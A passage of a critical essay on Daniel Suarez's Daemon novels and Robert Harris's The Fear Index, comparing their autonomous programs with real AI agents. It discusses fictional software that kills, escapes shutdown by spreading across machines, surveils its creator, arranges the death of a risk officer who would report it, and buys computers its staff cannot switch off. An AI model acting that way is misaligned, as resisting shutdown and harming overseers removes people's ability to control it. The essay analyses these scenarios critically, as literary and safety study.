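Considering only random destruction makes the design look more robust than it is, however. The copies run on similar corporate systems, and this similarity worried Suarez. He told Time that companies were connecting and unifying everything into a "vast monoculture". A monoculture lets one worm in everywhere, but it also lets engineers who find the gap close it everywhere, and the copies would then fail together. Sobol's threat to erase company data protects the Daemon from competent engineers, because no executive wants to be the first to let them try to close the gap.

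Philips points out that the program can use its money to buy goods and services, answers to no one and "has no fear of punishment". Its followers also defend it. One of them, Loki, infiltrates the government's task force and, when its staff discover him, sets off an attack that kills most of them. Merritt pursues him against orders. The Major, a Defense Department liaison officer loyal to the companies and contractors under attack, shoots Merritt because a public chase would attract attention.

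### Parasites and passwords

Suarez got the idea for the novel from his work as a consultant designing database systems for companies. He told Time he had noticed that an algorithm he was working on was directing a thousand people. From there, he said, it was a short step to imagining what somebody could do by writing bots and secretly putting them in the right places. Bots here are programs that run by themselves and do a job over a network. He used a pen name at first, partly because he wasn't sure his clients should know he was writing about hacking while he had access to their systems.

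Suarez turned this into a general argument in an August 2008 talk at San Francisco's Cowell Theater. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he said bots were already taking over, so the audience should forget about machines like HAL enslaving people in a few decades. Bots answered directory enquiries, collected road tolls, read license plates, tracked mobile phones and calculated the credit scores that determined whether people got mortgages. Businesses had installed bots because they were useful, and criminals ran others on hijacked computers to send spam.

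None of these programs was strong AI, meaning a machine with human-like general intelligence. According to the summary, they would not alarm a cleric but would terrify an epidemiologist, who knows that "parasites don't need to be smart to be dangerous". A tapeworm has no plan for its host, but does harm by feeding and reproducing inside a body that shelters it. The talk compares the growing network of computers and sensors to that body.

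In *Weak AI Will Win*, a blog post from the following day, Stray described Suarez's argument as rejecting the usual science-fiction script, in which vast intelligences debate whether biological life deserves to exist. According to Stray, Suarez argued that humanity can lose control "well before the appearance of consciousness on the internet", because people were already delegating decisions to lowly bots.

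The comparison with parasites suits a worm better than a credit-scoring program. A parasite reproduces without anybody's help, and natural selection has shaped it to do so. The credit program doesn't copy itself, and it would stop if the lender stopped paying for the computer. According to the summary, bots weren't evolving on their own "yet". The credit program keeps running because people find it profitable, a point Suarez made more clearly to Rieger three years later. He said that trading and scoring programs become institutions if they make money, attended by "a caste of high-tech priests" who alone know how they work. People also change their behavior to improve their scores, much as players try to reach a higher level in a game, and they are usually the ones who suffer when the systems err.

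In his example of a bot whose password dies with its owner, the death removes the one person who could change the bot's instructions but gives the bot no new ability. It goes on applying old rules to new circumstances. Whoever owns the building could still cut its power, unless the business depends on the bot or nobody knows which machine it runs on. Sobol deliberately creates the same situation with the Daemon, arranging both obstacles so that the program will be hard to remove after his expected death.

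Suarez ended the talk with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who cannot stop the broom he has enchanted, and warned that no master sorcerer would come back to break the spell. As a remedy, he proposed an encrypted darknet open only to verified humans, with augmented-reality tools for spotting bots and a few tame bots to help. This closely resembles the network in the novel, except that citizens would build Suarez's darknet to escape bots, while the novel's network is built by the Daemon, itself a bot, which controls who may enter.

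### Could Sobol have written it?

Rieger called the Daemon "implausibly accurate" and said that Sobol must have had supernatural powers to write so much software, test it and model the possible outcomes. He asked whether Suarez expected a breakthrough in software design or self-improving algorithms. Suarez replied that only an incremental advance was necessary. He agreed that no single person could write the Daemon, but said the same is true of most software, and Sobol had a company full of developers who didn't know what their work was for. The nearest thing to a self-improving algorithm was crowd-sourcing, in which the Daemon's followers extend the logic tree themselves and the system rewards them for improvements and kills them for sabotage.

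That explains who writes the code but not who tests it. Developers who don't know a program's purpose can test their own parts but not how the parts work together, and Sobol can't rehearse the world's reaction to his death. The trigger, the first killings and the recruitment of Gragg all have to work before the Daemon has any followers to correct a mistake.

Some parts of the design, such as watching for an obituary and moving money on a signal, were easy even in 2006. Paste's *Mean ghost in the machine*, an otherwise disappointed review, found the technical details believable. The Daemon runs on the computers of the companies it infects, so it doesn't need the acres of servers that Warwick supposed. Conversation was much harder for software of the time. The Daemon interrogates Mosely before accepting him, and a logic tree can do that only if it asks set questions and recognizes a limited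 range of answers. If Mosely had replied with a joke or a question of his own, the tree would have had no branch for it.

In the German-language review essay *Vom Dämonischen*, Barberi (2012) considers Suarez's novels much more than fiction because they draw on real studies of technologies for controlling and killing people. He also calls them Terminator-like stagings of a final battle between machines and humans. That description fits the Daemon's sword-carrying, riderless motorcycles but hardly fits the program that sends them.

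### AI agents and the Daemon

Since 2025 the obvious comparison for the Daemon has been with AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Most run on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Metavert's *Daemon (Daniel Suarez)*, an unsigned reference page, credits the novel with anticipating "the entire agentic AI paradigm" by nearly two decades. It argues that the Daemon is more realistic than Skynet because the Daemon reorganizes human behavior without becoming conscious or superintelligent. On this view, a program can transform a civilization if it is persistent, distributed, and operates at a scale no human organization can match.

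In a 2026 post on the dmcc blog, a blogger who had just reread both novels estimated that about 90 per cent of Suarez's predictions had come true. The blogger compared the Daemon's trigger to a "cron job", a command that a computer runs on a schedule, and had used OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, in much the same way. It woke up at set times, gathered information from the internet and acted on it without prompting. The blogger also matched several of Suarez's gadgets to real ones. Carnegie Mellon researchers have used wifi signals to reconstruct people's poses through walls, and Holosonics sells speakers whose sound only a person standing in the beam can hear.

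These examples show that someone could buy or build many of the Daemon's parts, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could combine them into a Daemon. The blogger partly recognizes this, noting that military drones have arrived but weaponized cars haven't, at least in the form Suarez imagined.

The closest parallel is RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, where AI agents can hire people to do physical jobs. The dmcc post reports that over 40,000 people registered within days, and calls the structure "identical" to the Daemon's recruitment. But registrations show how many people are willing to work, not how much work the agents offer. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter offered his services for two days and earned nothing. His experience alone can't settle how well the site works, but it suggests that signing up many people isn't enough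 to create an organization. The Daemon had already tested its recruits' abilities through Sobol's games, and it could threaten them as well as pay them.

The more important difference is who does the thinking. The Daemon sets a task, and its followers supply the judgement it lacks. With an AI agent the roles are largely reversed. A person says what they want, the language model works out the steps, and anyone the agent hires is there to do physical work. An agent can answer Mosely's joke, and it can try another route when a website changes, though nobody wrote a rule for that case. Specialists dispute whether this counts as understanding, but these abilities are the kind of evidence one would look for, and Suarez designed the Daemon to work without them.

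The Daemon and a language-model agent are also dangerous in different ways. Someone who obtained the Daemon's whole logic tree could in principle list what it would do in each situation, and Sobol or one of his followers wrote every instruction. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, because it generates each step from its current situation and can act differently on the same request. An agent may therefore choose a harmful method that neither its maker nor its user had thought of.

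The dmcc post instead attributes the difference between the Daemon and real AI to Sobol, since the Daemon has "an architect's intent behind every action". Real AI comes from hundreds of competing companies and laboratories, and the blogger suspects that overlapping systems with no one fully in control might be worse. They might be, but competition also means that no single program holds every company hostage.

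Many agents have a central point of control, which Sobol took care to avoid. If an agent sends each decision to a model on a company's servers, the company can stop it by refusing the requests. This makes the agent easier to stop than the Daemon, but it also gives the company a great deal of power. In TWiT's *Daniel Suarez* (2026), a conversation with the broadcaster Leo Laporte that November, Suarez discussed the risks of concentrating power in a few centralized technologies, and also AI models that run locally, on the user's machine. A local model frees its user from the company, but the company then can't switch the agent off. If the user dies while the agent is running, someone else has to find the machine to stop it.

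## Does the Daemon ever stop carrying out Sobol's plan?

Matthew Sobol dies before the first killing in *Daemon*, so nobody can ask him whether the program is still doing what he wants. It could depart from his wishes if it broke down or if its recruits used it for their own purposes. Suarez left breakdowns almost entirely out of the published novels. The sequel, *Freedom™*, is about the recruits, and in it the Daemon's killings largely give way to farms, workshops and voting.

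### A will without an executor

There is a strong case that Sobol is an ordinary villain, although he is dead. Before he died, he chose Joseph Pavlos and Chopra Singh, who had worked on his software, to be killed first. He recorded the threat that the Daemon delivers to executives of the companies it infects. He also prepared a welcome for Brian Gragg, the identity thief who becomes Loki, telling him that he has the "traits I need in my soldiers". Talking to Rieger, Suarez called Sobol the "antagonist" of the books.

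Sobol predicts that tens of millions of people will die if the Daemon succeeds and billions if it fails, because the world would then fall back to a seventeenth-century economy. His prediction appears in *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), a scholarly article on both novels.

This argument requires little evidence that a collapse is coming. Suppose the takeover is certain to kill 50 million people, and a collapse would kill five billion. The takeover then saves lives on average if it removes a risk of collapse greater than one in a hundred. Sobol could be 98 per cent sure that civilization would survive without him and still conclude that he should start killing. Anyone who forecasts a large enough disaster can excuse almost any massacre this way, and nobody can examine Sobol's forecast before he acts on it.

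Paste's reviewer complained that readers of *Daemon* never learn why Sobol went to so much trouble "to cause mayhem he can't profit from". That is a little unfair, because late in the book Sobol says he is at war with people who resist "necessary change" to protect their investments. But he doesn't explain how a game designer came to have this motive. Hibbert (2012) reviewed both volumes for a libertarian science-fiction newsletter, in *Daemon & Freedom*, and still thought Suarez had never made clear what Sobol was trying to prevent.

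The lack of profit is less puzzling if the Daemon resembles a will or a trust. People leave money to grandchildren they will never meet, and they can use a will to act on a grudge just as easily. But a will works through people who can refuse. If it instructs the executor to burn down a rival's shop, no court will enforce the instruction, and an executor who obeys commits arson. When a charitable trust's purpose becomes impossible, a judge can often redirect the money to a similar one. Many legal systems also limit how long a dead person can tie up property. Sobol's instructions have no such checks, because he gives them to software that can't refuse and that no judge oversees.

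Sobol's recruits can refuse their tasks, at some risk, but most don't. Hibbert found it disquieting that they accept unexplained tasks, including building and delivering weapons, because they need a job or want to belong. In the sequel, Peter Sebeck, the detective whom the Daemon framed, remarks that people will follow whatever instructions appear on a computer screen. The recruits share the blame for what they knowingly do, but their consent doesn't reduce Sobol's guilt, just as a killer's consent doesn't reduce the guilt of the man who hired him.

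### Sebeck's quest

The Daemon continues to kill at the start of *Freedom™*. It targets dozens of financial executives and hedge fund managers, and its armed, riderless motorcycles break into one billionaire's compound and hack him to death in his safe room. Most of the public still believes the Daemon was a hoax. Meanwhile, fuel reaches 18 dollars a gallon and unemployment climbs.

Sebeck is travelling the country on a quest Sobol set him. At the end of *Daemon*, a computer-generated avatar that delivers Sobol's prepared words tells Sebeck that Sobol suspects democracy can't survive in a technologically advanced society, because free people have too much power to destroy. Sebeck may prove him wrong, but if he fails, "humans will serve society" rather than the reverse. Sebeck hates Sobol for killing fellow officers, but he goes because he fears that Sobol will otherwise enslave everyone.

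Sebeck and another operative, Laney Price, follow the Thread, a glowing line that he can see only through darknet glasses. In New Mexico, a woman named Riley shows him a solar tower that her community is building to supply electricity and fresh water. The darknet's members call such settlements holons. Each one produces as much as it can for itself and trades with the others. In Greeley, Iowa, Hank Fossen, a farmer fighting a lawsuit from a seed company, discovers that his daughter has joined the darknet. She persuades him to grow food instead of industrial corn.

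Little in these places resembles the program that killed Pavlos and Singh, but the Daemon is still carrying out Sobol's plan, which produced its mildness in the sequel as well as its earlier violence. Riley explains to Sebeck that it becomes less virulent as it spreads and more ruthless as it contracts. Like a thermostat, it applies the same rule to a changed measurement. If its enemies drove it back to a few thousand followers, the killing would presumably resume.

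Financiers and military contractors try to drive the Daemon back. The Major, who shot Roy Merritt in the first book, helps direct their campaign from a base called Sky Ranch. He orders private soldiers to kill everyone in the holons, and Fossen dies defending Greeley. Meanwhile, the financiers prepare a second attack, Operation Exorcist, which uses the Daemon's own weapon against its followers and everyone else.

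That weapon is Destroy, the function that erases a disobedient company's data. The financiers' engineers believe they have learned how to trigger it. They plan to wipe out the data of almost 80 per cent of the world's most powerful corporations and blame the Daemon. They will send a malformed version of the command to the companies they have invested in, which should trap the function in an endless loop and make those companies immune. They would then control nearly every productive business left, and a three-day blackout would make the public eager for strong leaders.

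But Sobol planted the flaw as bait. When the financiers run their scripts, the Daemon broadcasts the plot to the public and wipes out their personal fortunes, while a recording of Sobol cheerfully thanks them for "invoking this event". Sobol, who has been dead since the start of the first novel, thus wins the decisive battle of the second. His prediction that somebody would want to exploit the flaw is one of his more believable ones. He didn't need to know who would find it or when, and the program only had to recognize a command. Security engineers set similar traps for intruders.

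### What the members change

Suarez says that Sobol's control fades. He told Rieger that Sobol gave the Daemon its first tasks, but members began to issue and manage their own as they gained power. By the time there were millions of them, the Daemon was "no longer the same construct that Sobol envisioned".

The best evidence for this in the story is Merritt, the FBI agent who survived the siege of Sobol's mansion. Members of the darknet admired his tenacity, and after his death they made him a folk hero, the Burning Man, with an avatar of the highest rank. The people of Greeley use the avatar to coordinate the counterattack that saves the town. When Loki later storms Sky Ranch and kills civilians as well as soldiers, members across the darknet give him many negative ratings. Merritt's avatar asks Loki to stop. When he refuses, it demotes him to level 10, which strips him of nearly all his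 power.

Sobol couldn't have planned Merritt's part in this, because he died before Merritt did anything that members would admire. The likeness of Merritt, whom Sobol's house nearly killed, strips Sobol's most powerful soldier of his rank. But Sobol designed the ranks, so demoting the soldier for bad conduct applies Sobol's rules even though it departs from his choice of soldier.

Loki gave the best-known statement of the case for the members when he told Natalie Philips, the cryptographer who led the government's task force, that the darknet is "just a reflection of the people in it". But Sobol chose those people, at least at first. Scripts in his games picked out the early recruits, who, according to Carson, were disproportionately misfits and sociopaths. By the time millions of ordinary people joined, the early recruits had a long head start in rank. When Sebeck and Ross look up how power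 is distributed, they find that relatively few people hold it in much of the world, and that reputations at each level average two stars out of five.

*From Parasite to Symbiont* goes further, saying that the darknet has "no votes, no appeals", but it is wrong about the votes. One character tells Sebeck that members vote many times a day on things that directly affect them. The complaint about appeals is stronger. The article describes a member who hoards communal goods and loses access to every service within hours. A vote can show what most members want without giving the person they voted against a hearing.

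Members also argue about questions that a vote can't easily settle. The darknet's legal system uses fMRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, to detect lies. *Brain Imaging and the Epistemology of Vision* (Hayles, 2015) discusses both novels in terms of brain imaging. In a passage quoted on charlesreid1, a reader's collection of quotations, a member reports that many people resent the random scans as an invasion of privacy. The same member argues that privacy must be weighed against the damage that lies do to public debate, and asks whether citizens of a democracy have a right to lie about important matters. Since Sobol is dead, someone else has to decide which lies matter enough to justify scanning people.

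Hayles's older argument that thinking always takes place in a particular body bears more directly on whether the Daemon has a mind. *From Parasite to Symbiont* draws on this argument to treat the Daemon as a physical system of cables, servers, supply chains and people. On that view, the Daemon contains understanding because its members understand things, and it departs from Sobol's wishes whenever enough of them do. The drawback is that "the Daemon" then means a whole society, and the program at its center still understands nothing.

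By this stage, the Daemon is more like a company than a will. Near the end of the first novel, Ross calls it "a new species of corporation". A company can outlive its founder and, under the charter he wrote, make decisions he never imagined. But shareholders can amend a charter or wind a company up. The darknet's members can add to the Daemon and vote on one another's work, but it kills people who try to wreck it. Only Sobol can let someone choose to end it, and he gives that choice to one man.

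### Yes or no

The Thread ends at a cemetery in Texas, where Sobol's avatar is waiting for Sebeck. Sobol calls what he did "reckless and irresponsible", and perhaps one of the worst things anyone has done, but says he saw no other way for people to change. He then asks Sebeck whether he should destroy the Daemon, and Sebeck lets it continue.

Even a simple logic tree could handle this conversation, because it only has to tell two words apart. Sebeck has spent months forming his opinion of the holons, the killings and the war, but the program receives only one word. Either answer carries out Sobol's instructions, since he arranged for the Daemon to obey both.

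Sebeck's answer still matters morally because, when he says no, a living person who knows what the Daemon has done chooses to keep it. He becomes partly responsible for what it does next, but not for the deaths of Pavlos and Singh, which happened before anyone asked him.

In *The Shockwave Rider*, Haflinger at least puts his new economy to a national vote, though his propositions are slanted, whereas Sobol consults only Sebeck, whom he chose himself. Sobol destroyed Sebeck's old life and then sent him on a route through the darknet's new power stations, farms and courts as they were being built. Hibbert also notes that the Daemon's opponents had by then shown how ruthless they could be, so the alternative looked terrible.

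Sebeck is still a better judge than a disciple would be, because he objects to the Daemon for most of the journey. In a shopping mall, he asks Price what gives Sobol the right to decide for everybody. Price replies that the public doesn't decide anything now and only chooses from the options it is given. In the cemetery, Sebeck can also only choose from the options he is given. He can't ask for a Daemon without Destroy, or for one that members can vote to abolish.

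### The errors Suarez cut

Suarez wrote scenes in which the Daemon goes wrong, but he cut them because they detracted from the thrust of the story, though he considered them accurate. He told Rieger that in these scenes it "erred-out" or left individual followers "marooned in a hopeless logic loop".

A program gets stuck in a loop when the condition for moving on is never met. Suppose the Daemon sends a recruit an order to deliver a machine part to a workshop and wait for confirmation, but the workshop has gone out of business. No confirmation arrives, so the Daemon repeats the order, and the recruit drives back to the closed workshop. He is afraid to give up because he knows the Daemon kills deserters. He might lose his job and savings, although neither Sobol nor anyone in the darknet wished him harm.

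In the published novels, the Daemon almost never fails to carry out Sobol's plan. People die because Sobol chose them, because they walked into defences he had set up, or because a member or an enemy of the darknet decided to kill them. Readers therefore have little reason to blame anything on the program's lack of understanding.

Such a clean record is very unlikely. Suppose one of Sobol's plans has 20 steps, each of which works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the plan fails if any step does. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. For the plan to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

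The Daemon can improve these odds by giving a failed delivery to another recruit, but it can't retry everything. If the trap meant for Pavlos had gone off a day early with no one nearby, the police could have examined it and questioned him.

*The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), an admiring review on the blog of the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes the same objection less formally. Readers have to accept that Sobol anticipates every major response over three years and prepares a plan for each, and that "everything happens without a glitch". The reviewer adds that he can't keep his own web browser working without regularly restarting the computer.

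One character in *Freedom™* points out that the darknet runs on the engine of Sobol's online games, which hackers had attacked in every way they could think of, so he had in effect used an army of teenage gamers to test it. That is a good reason to trust the engine against cheats and intruders, but the attacks could not have shown Sobol how the FBI would behave at his mansion, or whether a frightened executive would call the authorities despite the recorded threat.

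Hibbert called it "completely unbelievable" that one person could take over so much with the help of at most two colleagues. Sobol also had programmers who helped him unwittingly, but a larger group of programmers would make more mistakes.

The scenes that Suarez cut would have shown a system that succeeds while some of the people inside it get lost. He had a sound reason to cut them, since an enemy that keeps crashing isn't frightening. But the cuts also removed the harm that mindless software is most likely to do.

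Suarez also told Time that if the books have a theme, it is "unintended consequences". In the novels, these come mostly from the old economy, where businesses connected and streamlined everything to save money and so made civilization fragile. Sobol sees this weakness and exploits it.

### A villain on behalf of everyone else

Suarez planned the Daemon's change from menace to founder of a better society. He told Time that he had always thought of the two novels as one book, and that by early 2004 he had written 1,135 pages, which he split because a self-published novel that long would be too hard to sell. He wanted readers to start with "a horrible, scary villain" and then to wonder whether other villains were leading everyone to disaster.

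For a while, Suarez seems ready to do without villains. In the mall, Price tells Sebeck that there is "no conspiracy necessary" to explain how little freedom people have, because wealth has always accumulated and turned into political power. That would be a harm nobody planned. But Suarez then adds a conspiracy, with a secret headquarters, hired soldiers and a plan to rule the world. Hibbert rejected the view that malevolent people control much of the economy and will go to extremes to keep their influence. Readers who share Price's view also have reason to object, since he thought the system would do its damage without conspirators.

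Publishers Weekly's review of the sequel blamed both Sobol and the giant corporations trying to seize national governments and "enslave the populace". It presented the Daemon's "bots" as Sobol's instruments.

Carson gives the most sympathetic reading. He says that readers will at first take Sobol for "a sort of James Bond villain", but that the early sabotage turns out to be a diversion that protects the real project, the darknet. He calls the Daemon "just a midwife" to a society that goes on to exist for its own purposes. Carson had been writing about small workshops and self-reliant communities before he read the novels, so he was inclined to like the society that Sobol produces. He also says that the society outgrows the Daemon "as per Sobol's plan". The darknet's independence is therefore part of what Sobol planned, and if he deserves credit for it, he is also to blame for the deaths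 involved in achieving it.

Giguère (2013), in *A New Hegemonic Hope*, gives the Daemon itself a much larger part. He traces it to the *daimon* of Apuleius, a second-century Platonist who described an intermediate spirit that accompanies and counsels a thinker. Giguère argues that Suarez's Daemon is a "silent force" that directs human reflection. It has "no subjective presence" and is neither a person nor an operating system, and its only purpose seems to be to make people face the question of their own purpose. Relying partly on Loki's speech about reflection, he sees technology in the novels as a force that goes beyond any predetermined plan.

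This describes some members well. Fossen's daughter doesn't wait for Sobol to tell her what to plant, and a directing force with no mind of its own fits the program Suarez describes. But a force that directs people has to direct them somewhere, and Giguère takes the direction from Sobol, whose speech on "necessary change" he quotes at length. He also asks whether the Daemon motivates people by guiding them, by seducing them into giving up their judgement, or by following a plan that will move humanity forward, and he thinks the novels make these hard to separate. They are easier to separate when we consider the victims, because Pavlos and Singh had no chance to reflect on anything.

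Riley tells Sebeck that Sobol "was willing to be our villain to force necessary change", so that nobody else had to be. Sebeck answers that Sobol killed friends of his who had families. She asks whether he feels guilty about what settlers did to Native Americans. When he says it happened 150 years ago, she points out that Native Americans aren't getting the land back either. He later says there is "a theft at the heart" of the darknet's economy, and she half agrees, adding that this is true of many things people now admire.

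Riley has a point that people who inherit stolen goods didn't commit the theft and may do good with what they have. But this doesn't excuse Sobol, and she says she isn't defending him. Her remark that he volunteered to be a villain implies that he meant the harm, and Sobol accepts that description when he tells Sebeck that he "resolved to do something terrible".

The sequel spreads the blame among more people, but none of it falls on the software. Loki is to blame for the civilians at Sky Ranch, the Major for Greeley, and the financiers for Operation Exorcist. Sobol remains to blame for the killings he arranged, though many readers will forgive him because his enemies are worse. Suarez told Time that he opposes concentrations of power that answer to nobody, in government, business or religion. Sobol, who is dead and controls the world's company records, also answers to nobody, but the plot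 makes him look like the remedy.

The review in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) leaves open whether the darknet is a utopia. The reviewer imagines a dark age in which humans become "peripherals" in a computing grid that uses them for "its own incomprehensible agenda". Such a Daemon would have stopped carrying out Sobol's plan, but Suarez leaves that outcome to the reader's imagination. In the novels, the Daemon's agenda is easy to understand because Sobol keeps appearing to explain it.

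## Does the trading program in The Fear Index stay mindless?

Sobol's program carries out his plan after his death, but VIXAL-4, the trading program in *The Fear Index*, turns against its creator, Alexander Hoffmann, while he is alive. Hoffmann built it to make money for his hedge fund, and it makes a great deal. But it also takes risks that alarm his staff, arranges for people to spy on him and kills his chief risk officer. A mindless program could do some of these things, but not all of them. By the end of the novel, Hoffmann has bought 100 litres of petrol to burn the computers that VIXAL-4 runs on.

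### What the VIX measures

The novel's title is the nickname of the VIX, the Volatility Index of the Chicago Board Options Exchange. The exchange calculates it from the prices of options, which are contracts that give the holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price over a future period. An investor who fears a fall can buy the right to sell at today's price as insurance. The more investors want this protection, the more it costs. The VIX measures how large the price swings in an index of 500 large American companies would have to be over the next 30 days to justify these option prices.

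The VIX measures how far investors expect share prices to move, but not in which direction. It is an annual percentage, so dividing it by √12, or about 3.46, gives the expected swing over a month. A VIX of 20 implies a monthly swing of about 5.8 per cent. If swings follow a bell curve, share prices have roughly a two in three chance of ending the month within 5.8 per cent of where they began. In November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the VIX closed above 80, implying a monthly swing of about 23 per cent. People call it the fear index because investors pay most for protection when prices are falling.

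In *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance*, published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology, the finance scholar Paul Langley quotes Hoffmann's explanation of the VIX. Hoffmann tells investors who want the mathematics that the VIX is the square root of a certain swap rate, "quoted as an annualized variance". This is a mistake, because the square root of a variance is a standard deviation, and the exchange quotes the index as a standard deviation. He correctly tells everyone else that a higher index means greater uncertainty in the market.

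### How VIXAL-4 profits from panic

The VIX uses only option prices, but VIXAL-4 also reads news stories and, as it turns out, terrorist websites. It counts words such as "terror", "dread", "anthrax" and "nuclear", and compares their frequency with recent price movements. Nitzan and Bichler (2014), in *The capitalist algorithm*, quote Hoffmann's explanation from his sales pitch. He says that fear is historically the strongest emotion in economics, so the program can filter out the others fairly easily, and that frightened people behave predictably. He also thinks the internet exaggerates people's changes of mood, which makes prices swing more.

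Suppose that fear words normally make up 2 in every 10,000 words of news about airlines, and that airline shares have usually fallen by 1 per cent in the hour after this figure doubled. When the figure next reaches 4 in 10,000, VIXAL-4 sells airline shares short. It borrows five million shares, sells them at 10 euros, buys them back an hour later at 9.90 and returns them, which earns 500,000 euros before costs. The trade requires no understanding of what an airline is or what has frightened people, as long as the program sells before they do.

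Hoffmann calls VIXAL-4 an "autonomous machine-learning algorithm", meaning that it revises its own rules by comparing its predictions with what happened. In later trades it gives more weight to rules that have made money and less to rules that have lost it. Nobody has to approve each change, so after a while there may be nobody at the fund who knows why the program is buying or selling.

Such a program can easily pick up false rules. If it tests 10,000 pairings of a word with a share, and keeps any pattern that chance would produce only once in a hundred tries, it will keep about 100 meaningless patterns. Testing those 100 on new data by the same standard leaves about one. Hoffmann therefore has some reason to tell investors that the program will improve as it collects more data. Orthofer (2012), reviewing *The Fear Index* for the Complete Review, nevertheless doubted that any program could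 sort through so much information as efficiently as VIXAL-4 supposedly does.

The fund has returned 83 per cent over three years, or about 22 per cent a year, while the markets have slumped. Its analysts no longer make the deals. The National's *Robert Harris* quotes the novel's comparison to a lazy driver who relies on parking sensors and satellite navigation, and a remark by Hugo Quarry, Hoffmann's business partner, that he gets richer every day without being sure how. This resembles the dull transfer of authority that worries Parra-Orlandoni, in which people let software decide because it is easier.

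Harris thought he had invented the idea of trading on public mood. After finishing the novel, he learned that real programs were already reading Facebook and Twitter to choose shares, he told NPR in *Robert Harris, In 'Fear' Of A Financial Frankenstein*.

### The airline and the hedges

Hoffmann and Quarry demonstrate VIXAL-4 to possible investors, who are baffled to see it betting against healthy companies. It has bought 12.5 million options to sell shares in Vista Airways at 7.28 euros each. Then the news channels show a Vista plane crashing at a Moscow airport. If the crash cut the share price to 5 euros, the fund would gain 2.28 euros per option, or 28.5 million euros in all, minus what it paid for them.

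At first, the program seems to have known about the plane crash in advance or caused it. According to *Robert Harris, The Fear Index*, a 2015 review essay, the novel reveals almost 100 pages later that terrorists destroyed the plane and that VIXAL-4 had picked up a warning posted on a jihadist website while the plane was still in the air. The essay points out that the program didn't malfunction, because it processed information and traded on it as Hoffmann designed it to.

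VIXAL-4's bet against the airline is the best example of mindlessness in the novel. A person who read and believed the warning would call the airline or the police, but the program treats it only as a sign that a price will fall. Nobody at the fund wanted the passengers to die or knew that the program had found the warning. The terrorists intended the deaths, but the fund profited from them without anyone intending it to.

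VIXAL-4 then stops hedging. A hedged fund makes bets that partly cancel out, such as buying shares in a strong airline and selling short those of a weak one. If all airlines fall, the gain on the second bet offsets the loss on the first. VIXAL-4 instead bets heavily on a general fall in the market. Ganapathi Rajamani, the chief risk officer, protests, and Quarry fires him.

Nitzan and Bichler explain the change by the fund's goal, which is to beat the average return. A fund that earns nothing still succeeds if the average falls by 10 per cent. VIXAL-4 can therefore do well by pushing the whole market down while betting on the fall, and Nitzan and Bichler attribute the crash at the end of the novel to the program. The real crash that day had several causes, including automated trading.

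An optimiser without awareness could do this too. It would only have to learn that prices tend to fall after it sells heavily, and that its bets then make money. It wouldn't need to know what a crash is, or that people lose their savings in one. Hoffmann comes to suspect that VIXAL-4's decisions are "not entirely compatible with our interest", even though the company's profits are rising. If VIXAL-4 had done nothing else, the harm would be an unintended failure, caused by a program pursuing its goal in a way its makers hadn't foreseen.

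### What VIXAL-4 does to Hoffmann

But the program also acts outside the market, mostly in Hoffmann's name, so he seems responsible for events he can't remember. He once had a breakdown at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and he starts to wonder whether he is going mad.

| What VIXAL-4 does | How it could help the program make money | Could a mindless optimiser do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the fund's offices and a warehouse full of computers | It gains computing power that the staff can't switch off | Yes, if it can make payments |
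| Moves money through Hoffmann's bank accounts | It can pay for everything else | Yes |
| Gets his medical records and has cameras hidden in his home and office | It can better predict the man who could shut it down | Perhaps, if it treats him as another source of data |
| Buys every work at his wife Gabrielle's exhibition | No obvious way | Possibly, but it has no reason to |
| Sends him a first edition of Darwin's book on the emotions, with a slip marking the chapter on fear | Only if his fear is useful | Doubtful |
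| Arranges for a stranger, Karp, to attack him at home | It removes a threat | No, because it has to persuade a stranger |
| Causes Rajamani's death in a lift shaft | He can't report the fund | No, because it has to foresee what he will do |
| Runs on other computers after the warehouse burns | It can go on trading | Yes, as Brunner's worms do |

The purchases of property and computers are the easiest to explain. More computing power helps with almost any goal, so a program that can spend money and measure its profits might well buy some. The program's spread also has a precedent in the novel: an earlier version got into CERN's computers, and the laboratory dismissed Hoffmann when he refused to restrain it.

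Other acts need abilities that a trading program wouldn't have. To order a book from a dealer in Amsterdam, the program must write a plausible message, pay and give an address. Orthofer objected in 2012 that even this, one of the program's simplest tricks in his view, was far beyond any existing software. AI agents can now order books, but they do it by coping with surprises, which is a sign of understanding. Harris therefore predicted what software would do better than Orthofer allowed, but the software that can do it isn't mindless.

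The Darwin book is harder to explain as a means to profit. The National's reviewer describes VIXAL-4 as able to research human fears, so it may be studying Hoffmann, but one man's terror is little guide to a market in which millions of people trade. Hoffmann has told investors that frightened people are predictable, and a program might benefit from having a predictable owner. But frightening him is bad for the program, because he had no reason to distrust it until somebody began to persecute him. A program pursuing only profit would have left him alone.

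The slip marking the chapter on fear makes sense only as a message that its reader will feel is meant for him. The National's reviewer notices that the intruder, Karp, closely resembles a photograph in the book of an old man in terror, so if VIXAL-4 chose Karp for his face, it was staging a scene.

Recruiting Karp takes still more skill. Commonweal's *fear factor* calls him an "on-line partner in death", because he believes that he has arranged the encounter with Hoffmann over the internet. VIXAL-4 has to find a man willing to kill, win his confidence and get him past an alarm system. The Daemon also recruits dangerous strangers, but it uses speeches and tests that Sobol prepared, whereas nobody wrote VIXAL-4's messages to Karp for it.

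The clearest case is the death of Rajamani, who falls down a lift shaft soon after he is dismissed and threatens to report the company's illegal activities. If killing him took five steps in the right order, with 20 possible actions at each, an optimiser learning by trial and error would have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences to search. VIXAL-4 succeeds at the first attempt, so it must have predicted that Rajamani would talk, that this could stop the trading and that a fall would kill him. Sobol did that kind of thinking for the Daemon when he chose its first victims and set the traps.

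Evolution doesn't explain how VIXAL-4 could learn to kill without a mind. Harris encourages the comparison with epigraphs from Darwin, and Commonweal's reviewer sees an evolutionary struggle between organic life and machine intelligence. Natural selection does produce creatures that look purposeful although nobody planned them, but it works by discarding failures over many generations. Even if VIXAL-4 tests millions of trading rules against one another, it discards none of them for failing to kill somebody.

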